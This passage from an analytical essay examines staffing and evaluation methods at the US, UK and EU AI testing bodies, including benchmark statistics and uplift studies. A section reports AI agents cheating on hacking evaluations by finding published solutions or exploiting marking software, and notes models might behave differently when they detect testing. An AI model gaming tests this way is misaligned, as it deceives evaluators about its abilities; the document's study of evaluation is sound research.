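Schwartz's account of AI risk fits this background. In the interview *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), she argued that the hardest risks come less from what the tools can do than from how people use them. She said most evaluations "give the system a survey" and score the output. A researcher with this view will want volunteers and annotators, which ARIA had.

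The US centre had a more mixed leadership than its critics suggested. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named five people to join its director, Elizabeth Kelly, and its chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi. U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives their careers:

| Person | Post at the centre | Earlier career |
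|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Ran a team at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Anthropologist who managed defence and intelligence research |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Political scientist at Stanford who had directed its ethics centre |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Researcher on technology's social impact, consultant to the UN human rights office |
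| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer | Lawyer and government manager |

Only Christiano came from AI safety research. At OpenAI he had pioneered a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. He had also launched the group that became METR, which tests leading models for dangerous capabilities. Three of the other four had backgrounds in social science or ethics, and Latonero had worked on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

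But Raimondo put Christiano in charge of designing and running the tests, with a focus on "capabilities of national security concern". Reich dealt with civil society groups, Latonero with other governments, and Russell with the centre's strategy. So the three senior people who might have argued for testing for discrimination did not run the tests, which a count of backgrounds alone would not show.

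### The reported revolt over Paul Christiano

A month before Raimondo's announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's potential appointment. They feared that the institute's objectivity would be compromised by his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the distant future should have priority. Many people in both movements see an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems.

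The appointment did happen, but the rest of the story relied on at least two anonymous sources, and VentureBeat published it before Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano had replied. One source alleged that the department had rushed the hiring through without staff knowing. The article also reported that Raimondo had made the choice personally. Neither claim has been publicly confirmed, and no NIST scientist appears to have resigned publicly over it. Some staff were probably unhappy, but nobody has established that there were enough of them to call it a "revolt".

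Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Biden had asked NIST in an executive order to work on weapons risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for this. He also sympathised with the staff, because NIST was used to closely grounded measurement and was now trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks". He pointed out that the order's deadlines required NIST to hire quickly.

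Christiano's views were unusual for a federal official. He had publicly estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, and SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that others had called him a former AI "doomer". Such a belief could affect which tests a person chooses or how he reads a borderline result, though it doesn't make a test wrong. A conviction that harm comes from ordinary use could affect Schwartz's choices in the same way. The usual protection is for somebody with different assumptions to check the work. The centre ran its 2024 model tests jointly with the UK institute, but this was a weak check on Christiano's assumptions because he had advised the taskforce that became that institute.

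In December 2023, lawmakers from both parties on the House science committee had made a better documented complaint in a letter to NIST about a planned research partnership with RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. According to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*, they criticised NIST for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competition for the grants. That objection would apply whatever RAND's researchers believed. An open competition might also have let harm-centred groups apply.

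### Britain started with security officials and safety researchers

The British government chose most of its first advisers and partners before it wrote the institute's founding paper. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced in September 2023 that its advisory board would span AI research and national security. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists all seven members.

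Three board members worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, who directs the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Christiano. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor, and Matt Clifford, the technology investor who prepared the Bletchley summit. Nobody on the board had made a career of studying discrimination or privacy.

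The taskforce also signed up nine partner organisations. Three were AI safety non-profits: ARC Evals (now METR), Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Trail of Bits contributed expertise in cyberattacks, Gryphon Scientific in biosecurity, and RAND in security policy. Faculty and Advai were British AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works to give the public a say in how companies develop AI, was the closest of the nine to the harm-centred tradition.

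ARC Evals was a practical choice. According to the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, it had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, checking whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources. Very few organisations outside the companies had done similar tests.

Similarly, the taskforce's early research staff had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley. The machine-learning researchers Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge helped lead the research.

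By its second report, the taskforce had tripled its research team and added two partners, Apollo Research and OpenMined, bringing its total number of partners to 11. Apollo Research studies loss of control, while OpenMined builds tools that let outsiders study AI systems without exposing private data. In *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth put the team's combined experience of frontier AI research at 150 years, a measure that excludes years spent auditing welfare software or hiring tools.

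In the clearest exception to the pattern, the taskforce recruited Chowdhury to evaluate social harms, along with Jade Leung from OpenAI, an expert in safety protocols and governance (techUK, 2024). Each tradition was small enough that two governments called on the same people. Chowdhury worked for both the British taskforce and ARIA, and Christiano advised the taskforce before joining the US centre.

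That winter, leaders from DeepMind and Oxford joined UK AISI along with 23 more researchers, according to its *Third progress report*. Geoffrey Irving had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience who had also worked at DeepMind, took charge of societal impacts. The institute reported that by May 2024, Irving, Summerfield and Gal were research directors, Leung was chief technology officer, and it had more than 30 technical researchers.

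### The EU relied on academics and former officials

The European Commission appointed nine chairs and vice-chairs to draft the parts of the Code on systemic risk. The chairs of the three working groups were Bengio; Matthias Samwald, who researches medical AI in Vienna; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who writes on technology and democracy.

Several of their deputies came from AI safety or governance. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Daniel Privitera had founded a Berlin think tank and helped write the International AI Safety Report. Alexander Zacherl had worked at DeepMind and the UK institute. Nitarshan Rajkumar had advised the British science secretary and helped set up that institute. Anka Reuel was a computer scientist at Stanford. Marta Ziosi had the most direct experience of harm-centred research. She had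 studied bias in a tool that American police used to predict crime.

The AI Office has a narrower choice of staff because EU employment rules normally require citizenship of a member state. That excludes most of the Americans and Britons who had tested leading models by 2024. The Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, is an economist and long-serving Commission official. When the Commission set up the Office's structure in 2024, it created a unit for AI safety and planned for about 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. The Office's evaluation unit has 36 people and also uses contractors. The contractor leading the weapons work is FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation.

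The AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to have up-to-date expertise in AI and to be independent of the companies that provide it. The Commission's 2025 call for members sought 60 people. The independence rule excludes current employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, who know most about the newest models, but not academics who once worked there.

### Counting the people with documented careers

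The table places each person or organisation in one column, according to their main earlier work.

| Group | Total | AI safety groups and leading AI companies | Machine learning and computing | Social science, ethics and public participation | Security | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's leads, 2024 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| US centre's leadership, April 2024 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
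| UK taskforce's advisers, September 2023 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| UK taskforce's partner organisations, late 2023 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| EU Code's chairs and vice-chairs for systemic risk | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Bengio is listed under machine learning because of his scientific career, but he has also become one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe from AI. Russell is listed as a social scientist, but he spent more than a decade managing research for defence and intelligence agencies. Reclassifying both would shift the American row away from social science and the British and European rows towards AI safety.

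The table also has large gaps. It omits the EU's scientific panel and the ordinary staff at all three bodies, who run most of the tests. Neither the US centre nor the EU evaluation unit appears to have published a full list of its staff and their previous employers, so nobody can reliably say what share of either's staff came from AI companies.

Two careers give some idea of who joined the US centre below its leadership. Ben Edelman, its head of agent security, has a doctorate in computer science from Harvard and studied how AI models learn, according to TechCongress' *Ben Edelman*. Ryan Steed came from AI ethics. As a doctoral student, he examined "privacy and equity in algorithmic systems", according to Meta's *Ryan Steed*, and he had earlier measured human-like biases in image models. His personal website, *Ryan Steed*, dates his arrival to August 2025, two months after Lutnick removed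 discrimination from the centre's mandate.

Another such recruit to the centre's work was Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, who had published research on fairness in risk scores. NIST's *Ryan Steed (Assoc)* lists a report on statistical models for AI evaluation that Steed wrote with him and four others. Two people are a small sample, but they show that the centre still used researchers trained in fairness, at least for their statistics.

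### A broad consortium and a small budget

The centre could reach many more people through its consortium than it could employ. More than 200 organisations had joined by the official launch in February 2024, including universities such as Stanford, companies such as Meta, and groups from both AI ethics and AI safety, such as Humane Intelligence and METR. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple also joined, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025).

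Members could contribute advice and expertise but had no control over the centre's tests, so the membership of civil society groups is poor evidence of what the centre measured. Membership also cost the government very little, which mattered because the centre had hardly any money.

In March 2024, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million to establish the US centre. In November 2026 its allocation was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. That implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. The EU's tender for outside testing was worth about the same as the US centre's annual allocation.

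NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress in May 2024 that a reduced budget had also forced the agency as a whole to freeze hiring, take on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and scale back some programmes (AIP, 2024). NIST had about 3,400 employees and another 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). ARIA depended on such outsiders, and four of the 12 people who wrote its December 2024 design document were associates rather than NIST staff.

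The US centre had more than two dozen staff in early 2025, according to *US AI Safety Institute director leaves* (2025). In a team that size, one senior appointment can change what the whole organisation is able to test. The British institute already had more technical researchers nine months earlier, enough to run persuasion experiments and practice cyber networks at the same time.

Some of the British work needed no background in AI ethics or AI safety. In 2023 the taskforce advertised for a senior software engineer to build tools for its team where ready-made software was unavailable or not good enough, according to Computer Weekly. The taskforce asked for experience in building software and upholding privacy and security standards.

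### The dismissals of 2025

In February 2025, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss up to 500 people at NIST. The plan was part of a campaign by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting team, to dismiss employees on probation, usually those in their first year. Most of the US centre's staff were on probation because the centre was new. Axios could not tell whether the administration was targeting them because of the subject they worked on or because they were the easiest to fire.

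People from both AI ethics and AI safety defended the centre. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the civil-liberties group CDT said closing it would undermine efforts to make AI tools safe and effective. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which focuses on catastrophic risk, warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological dangers. Meyer wrote that the cuts might end the centre.

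In early March 2025, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 2 percent of its staff, rather than 500, which would have been 15 percent. According to Axios' *DOGE cuts NIST staff* (2025), 42 of those dismissed worked in the offices that subsidise computer-chip factories, and none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) quotes a dismissed employee who told GovExec that NIST apparently believed a recent court ruling against such firings did not apply to it. By May, the centre had narrowly avoided major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

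Kelly announced her departure in February, a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). She later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models the centre had tested under her. Locascio had already left for the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates industry standards. Neither the centre nor NIST therefore had a permanent head while the new administration decided what to do with the centre.

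NIST published the pilot report that November with eight authors, all of whom had worked on the design document. Schwartz, Waters, Jones and Shomik Jain had also worked on that document but were not listed. Five of the original 12 were still credited on the September 2026 planning manual, according to NIST's *Search Publications by* page. Some of the people no longer listed may only have moved to other work, but Schwartz, ARIA's founder, had left, since by then she was describing herself as a former civil servant.

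She and Waters founded Civitaas Insights, a company that tests how AI works in practice. It began inside Humane Intelligence, Chowdhury's non-profit, according to Schwartz's *Contextual Awareness is All You Need*. Waters also joined the Center for Responsible AI at Virginia State University. In May 2025, *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) called for a new system of evaluation that would study AI's effects in the real world. Six of the people who published it had helped to plan or design ARIA.

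The idea behind ARIA therefore continued in the private sector, with the same complaint about existing tests. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that organisations lack dependable evidence of what AI does in their own workplaces when they decide whether to use it. A company selling tests has to study what its customers will pay for. A hospital might buy a study of its own chatbot, but it has little reason to pay for a public comparison of how the leading models treat different groups of people.

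The centre's links with AI companies continued after the change of president. The Trump administration had mocked "hand-wringing about safety", but it still turned to the same small group of people. Its first choice for a new director in April 2026 was Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*).

### Did hiring decide what they tested?

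The dates count against this explanation in the United States. Biden's order listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication in October 2023, almost six months before the US centre announced Christiano's appointment. Raimondo needed somebody who could test for the dangers on that list. He may have influenced how the centre tested for dangerous capabilities, but the decision to test for them was made before he was appointed.

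In Britain the advisers and safety partners were in place two months before the founding paper, so they could have shaped it. Nobody on the advisory board specialised in biased outputs or systemic discrimination, but officials included both among the subjects for early tests. Hiring seems to have mattered more afterwards. From its long list of subjects, the institute put most of its effort into those its researchers already knew how to test. Its work on society followed the same pattern. Summerfield, who led that work, had spent his career studying how people learn and make decisions, and the institute published large studies of persuasion and emotional reliance but nothing further on discrimination.

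Even there, hiring and political instructions are hard to separate, because ministers chose the person who did the hiring. Ian Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" two months before Rishi Sunak's government appointed him to lead the taskforce. Ministers therefore had good reason to expect the kind of people he recruited.

Changes of direction are easier to explain, because a cause that stayed the same can't account for them. After 2024, instructions from ministers and the White House explain these changes much better than recruitment does. The same nine people put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list in the first draft of the EU Code and made it optional in the third, after receiving hundreds of comments and working closer to companies' existing safety frameworks. In Britain, Hogarth was still chair when Peter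 Kyle ruled out work on bias. The US centre began scoring models for Chinese propaganda because the White House told it to, and it hired a researcher with a background in equity just after losing its mandate to study discrimination.

Agreements with companies are a limited explanation for which tests the bodies chose. The US centre needed such agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and groups representing both companies lobbied Congress to make the centre permanent, so its staff might naturally avoid tests that embarrassed the companies. But a report that a model can help with a cyberattack is embarrassing too, and anyone can run a test like the UK institute's career-advice one without an agreement if the model is already on sale.

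The supply of testers better explains the number of safety researchers. In 2023, hardly anybody outside the AI companies, ARC Evals and a few similar groups had tested a leading model for dangerous abilities. A government that wanted such tests within months had to hire from those organisations or wait for universities to train others.

Experienced bias testers were available, so a shortage doesn't explain why so few hires came from the harm-centred tradition. In November 2022, after buying Twitter, Musk dismissed most of the ethics team that Chowdhury had led. The British government set up its taskforce five months later.

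## Did the two kinds of testing come to share methods?

By early 2026 ARIA's founder had left NIST, and the US centre no longer had a mandate to study discrimination. Yet in its guidance that year, the centre advised testers to state exactly what a test measures, observe real people using a system, and keep monitoring it after release, as ethics researchers had long urged.

A safety researcher could have reached the same practice without reading any AI ethics, because both traditions took much of their method from psychology, medicine and statistics. A citation, an author who had worked on both kinds of testing, or a statement by the drafters about where their ideas came from would be better evidence of influence than the similarity alone.

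### Saying what a test measures

NIST released its draft of AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026. In an automated benchmark, software gives a model a set of tasks and marks the answers, often using a second model as the judge. The guide is mainly for technical staff, and its three parts cover defining the objective and choosing benchmarks to match, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

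Suppose a bank wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for its customers. No benchmark can measure anything so vague, so the bank might decide to measure how often the chatbot states a wrong interest rate when a customer asks about an account. Measurement specialists call the thing to be measured a construct. Once the bank has defined the construct, staff can see that a general finance exam would be a poor test, because a model could pass it and still misquote the bank's own rates.

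In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators that builds on NIST's draft. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. The guide tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, define the construct precisely, state what it leaves out, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures it. It also tells them to read individual questions where they can and consider whether the model might have seen them during training.

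The network warns that automation pushes testers towards measuring what software can easily mark, a "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". It suggests checking automated marks against human judgements on a representative sample. ARIA also used human judgement, with seven people reading conversations.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, in the 1950s to judge tests of personality and ability. In 2021, well before the US centre existed, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied it to AI ethics in their paper *Measurement and Fairness*. A program that predicts crime from arrest records, for example, partly measures where the police patrol.

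The wording of the network's guide shows a more direct link. In 2025 Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues, some of them from the UK institute, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and published a checklist for construct validity. Several of the guide's instructions follow that checklist almost word for word. The civil-rights group NFHA cites a *Guardian* article about the same review in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Government testers and their critics therefore drew on the same research, though it covered benchmarks of every kind and belonged to neither AI ethics nor AI safety.

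### A civil-rights group tries the method

Seventeen other organisations, including EPIC and CDT, signed the letter from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA). NFHA had tried using NIST's draft to check whether language models that recommend homes steer buyers of different races towards different areas. A matched-pair test would change only the buyer's race and compare the neighbourhoods a model suggests.

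The signatories praised NIST's effort to make evaluations valid and reproducible, but concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first part of the guide, where an evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator could follow every later instruction and never look for discrimination. The signatories asked NIST to recommend two checks for systems used in areas such as housing, lending and employment. These would look for disparate treatment, where a model responds differently to identical requests from different groups, and disparate impact, where a system's results leave one group worse off.

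NFHA also reported that staff who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. They worried that a company might withdraw the model they used as a judge, which would break the test. For high-stakes systems, they wanted human review, red teaming and field testing as well as automated tests.

I find it hard to think of better evidence that the method itself is neutral between the traditions.

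A centre with a national security mandate wrote the guide, and housing campaigners used it to look for racial steering. NIST said the draft drew on the centre's experience of testing models with leading American AI organisations and on measurement research "at NIST and beyond". That research could include ARIA, but NIST did not name it.

### How certain is a score?

In February 2026 NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues on the statistics of benchmark scores. It separates two quantities that a single percentage can hide. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, "benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" is an estimate of its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

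In a hypothetical benchmark, a model attempts each of 100 biology questions ten times. It succeeds 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 30 percent of the time on the other half, so its score is about 60 percent. If the tester cares only about these 100 questions, the only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers between attempts. The variance of a single attempt averages 0.15, so the standard error over 1,000 attempts is √(0.15/1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is about 2.4 points.

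To make a claim about biology questions in general, the tester also has to account for the choice of questions, since another 100 might have been easier or harder. The variance in success rates between questions is 0.09, so the standard error becomes √(0.09/100 + 0.15/1,000), or 3.2 points.

| Invented test | Margin for these questions | Margin for all such questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 10 attempts each | ±2.4 points | ±6.4 points |
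| 100 questions, 100 attempts each | ±0.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 400 questions, 10 attempts each | ±1.2 points | ±3.2 points |

If the tester runs ten times as many attempts, the first margin becomes tiny but the second barely changes. To shrink the second, the tester has to write more questions. Similarly, a bias auditor who runs 20 pairs of CVs thousands of times will know precisely how a model treats those pairs but little about how it treats job applicants in general.

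Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalised linear mixed models, which are closely related to the item response theory that the centre used to estimate DeepSeek's lag. A simple version assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve. These models can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages if their assumptions fit the data.

The UK institute had developed a similar approach, HiBayES, in 2025. It uses hierarchical Bayesian models. If an agent tries each of 12 hacking tasks five times, a simple average treats the results as 60 independent attempts. But five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the average looks more certain than it is. A hierarchical model estimates the success rate for each task and for the whole group at once, with a range of plausible values for both.

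The two traditions did share people here. AI 800-3 has six authors, including Steed and Kwegyir-Aggrey, the centre's recruits from fairness research. Lennart Luettgau, who led the UK institute's trials on chatbots and voters, also led HiBayES, and Chris Summerfield, the head of the institute's societal research, was a co-author. At both bodies, researchers with experience of social questions helped develop statistical methods that suit tests of dangerous capabilities. But testers can use these methods without studying fairness or societal effects.

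### Agents that cheat, and systems in use

The US centre's research blog has a post called *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, and the UK institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating undermines construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In a typical hacking test, the agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. An agent with internet access might instead find a published solution, or it might exploit a fault in the marking software. Either way, it gets full marks without showing the skill the tester wanted to measure.

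Testers can restrict internet access, repair the marking software and read the record of what the agent did. Reading the record makes capability testing more like ARIA, where annotators read whole conversations because a final score would leave out too much. A bias test can fail in a similar way if a model recognises that it is being tested and treats everyone equally only during the test.

Ethics researchers had also long called for monitoring AI systems after release, and NIST addressed this in AI 800-4. According to NIST, the report uses practitioner workshops and a systematic literature review to identify current practices and challenges. It is therefore more a survey of an unsettled field than a set of instructions.

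NIST also held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". A recruitment tool that unintentionally marks down women would fit that description. But Trump's AI Action Plan prompted the work, and the first item on NIST's list of future work is to update its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents. Incident teams usually start with an alarm or a report, but discrimination may become visible only when somebody compares thousands of decisions, so a monitoring system designed around break-ins could easily miss it.

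### How an uplift study works

Uplift studies come closest to meeting the second demand, which was for tests with real users. NIST published the US centre's draft on these studies, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), in November 2026. The benchmark guide, published ten months earlier, had included no role for human participants.

The details of uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't, are hard to get right. In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues at RAND and several universities interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies, and discussed 16 studies with them. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), sorts the problems into four phases of research: design, recruitment, execution and documentation. The phases don't come from NIST, but anybody who follows official guidance on uplift will face the same problems.

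Researchers designing a study first choose a task and decide what counts as success. For weapons, they need a harmless stand-in that requires similar skills. ARIA faced this problem of finding a stand-in with its television spoilers. Researchers then decide what the comparison group may use. The internet used to be an obvious choice, but search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so a group using ordinary search may also be using AI.

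Most of the studies recruited volunteers through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. These volunteers may differ from the people a government worries about, and they vary in how well they use AI. A practised user may get good advice from a model that gives a beginner nothing useful, so a study can measure its participants' experience with chatbots instead. Researchers can reduce this effect by training all participants first, although a trained group may no longer resemble the public.

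A company may update its model while a study is running, so that early and late participants use different products. Paskov and colleagues rate this as the only one of their nine problems that is specific to language models, with little precedent in other trials. In a drug trial, for example, the formula stays the same from patient to patient. The experts suggest using a fixed version of the model throughout.

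People in the comparison group may also secretly use a chatbot. Suppose 40 percent of people succeed with the model and 25 percent without it. If a fifth of the comparison group cheats and does as well as the people given the model, the comparison group's success rate rises to 28 percent, and the measured uplift falls from 15 points to 12. Participants also know whether they have the model, and those without it may give up sooner because they expect to fail.

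Last, researchers have to document what they did and explain what the results mean. Of the 16 studies, nine had been published and four were under review, but the teams did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Published reports often leave out details too, so an outsider may learn that a model gave "little uplift" without learning what the comparison group was allowed to use.

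Sample size also limits the studies, which had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. If 110 people were divided equally and, again, 40 percent succeeded with the model and 25 percent without it, the 95 percent interval for the 15-point difference would run from about −2 to 32 points, which is consistent with no effect or a very large one. To narrow the margin to 5 points either way, researchers would need about 660 people in each group.

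### An uplift study that found no clear uplift

In summer 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled recovering a virus from genetic material. About 5 percent of those with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. The difference amounts to roughly one person, so it is almost no evidence of whether the models helped or hindered. The model group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

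The UK institute's earlier study had found a large effect on novices' ability to write a workable plan for the same kind of work. The two results are compatible because one study measured writing a plan and the other measured carrying it out. A government that had seen only one result would have misunderstood what "biology uplift" meant in 2025.

One popular explanation for the laboratory result was tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain only by doing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation, that the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio found this by reading the participants' conversations with the models. A 2026 model gave correct advice on points where a mid-2025 model had been wrong.

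If novices in the trial had failed only because they lacked practical skill, better models might not have helped them much. But if bad advice from the models was part of the cause, the result was already out of date when the analysis appeared. Uplift studies are slow, and a finding of no effect can become outdated within a year.

Rodriguez and colleagues reached this conclusion with a method that also resembles ARIA's. The experiment showed whether people succeeded, but somebody had to read the conversations to learn why. ARIA included this kind of reading from the start but lacked an experiment to show whether people succeeded.

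### Uplift studies and ARIA compared

| | Typical uplift study | ARIA field test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People recruited for a task, with a median of 110 per study | Testers trying submitted applications, 19 of them in the published scores |
| Comparison group | People doing the same task without the model | None |
| Outcome | How well people do the task | Questionnaires, and annotators' judgements of conversations |
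| Harm measured | Often help to an attacker, sometimes no harm at all | Stand-ins for leaks, poor personalisation and false information |

ARIA's main weakness compared with an uplift study is that it had no comparison group. When a tester planned a bad trip with a chatbot, NIST could not tell whether the same person would have planned a worse one with a guidebook. The uplift studies, however, usually set a defined task, so they can miss the unexpected behaviour that ARIA's free sessions were meant to bring out.

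The two kinds of testing also have different standards for success. Accurate and complete answers count in a chatbot's favor in ARIA, but they are a sign of danger in a study of weapons risk, because the person they help is standing in for an attacker.

Researchers can use uplift studies to examine more than weapons risks. Of the 16 studies discussed by Paskov and colleagues, seven looked at worst-case misuse, while others covered subjects such as medicine and software engineering. The UK institute's voter trials used the same design, comparing AI with internet search. To study discrimination, researchers could ask two groups of recruiters to shortlist candidates from the same CVs and give only one group a model. They could then see whether the model widened or narrowed the gap between men and women. This would measure whether people end up worse off than they would without AI, a concern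 that NIST's generative AI profile highlighted in 2024.

There is little sign that uplift researchers took their method from ARIA. Paskov and colleagues trace the method to medicine, economics and human-computer interaction, and their terms for validity to an established tradition in social science. None of ARIA's five leads is among the paper's ten authors. Two of those leads came from fields that study how people use computers, which suggests the two methods have a common origin. Half of the 16 studies had social scientists on their teams, so uplift research is less dominated by computer scientists than most model testing.

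### What governments tested together

The American and British bodies have tested models together since late 2024. Their first joint reports covered an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking puzzles (45 percent), and the best of the older models used for comparison solved 14 (35 percent). As an estimate of o1's ability on such puzzles in general, 45 percent has a margin of about 15 points either way. AI 800-3 later recommended that evaluators consider this kind of uncertainty. Comparing the models puzzle by puzzle would be more precise, since both attempted the same ones.

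The wider network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, covered more kinds of harm in its joint exercises. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it added false claims when answering from a given text.

Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025. Participants tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, as well as attempts to jailbreak the models. People and a language model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the automated judge was more reliable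 in some cases than in others.

This was probably the closest that governments came to combining the two traditions in one test. The harms included crime and privacy, and the comparison between languages worked like a bias audit. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Telugu, an attacker can exploit the gap, and Telugu speakers also get a less safe product. The participants named in the report came from all of the network's ten members except the United States.

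A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led those on cyberattack. The participants concentrated on problems with the tests themselves and avoided ranking the models. That was sensible for a new kind of test, but the exercise provided little evidence of how safe any agent was.

### Agreement on measurement

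The network later dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members explain that they have "re-focused" on the science behind evaluations. The new name suits governments that disagree about which risks to study, because they can all support better measurement.

In December 2025 the US centre hosted the network's members and industry representatives in San Diego, and the following February the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the consensus as preliminary and says it reflects much of the centre's work, including the draft of AI 800-2. The American draft's influence can therefore be traced through the February list to the July guide, which acknowledges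 drawing on AI 800-2.

The members gave different reasons for taking part. NIST said that the US centre wanted practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote in July about building trust and helping organisations adopt AI confidently. For European testers, some of the same standards have legal weight, because the EU's Code requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluator can meet all three standards in a bioweapons test even if the model's developer decides that discrimination isn't a systemic risk.

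The network also used an example from hiring, a frequent subject of arguments about bias. An employer might want a tool that misses few strong candidates, or one that lets few weak candidates through, and the guide says that business objectives should shape the test. That advice is correct but incomplete, because an employer could choose either aim, measure it well and never check whether the tool's mistakes affect women more often.

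Researchers associated with fairness did have some influence on the guide. For advice on testing agents, the network refers readers to METR and to reliability research from the Princeton group around Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) had presented findings from the same line of work to NIST. This research was about whether agents work dependably, so the researchers again influenced method.

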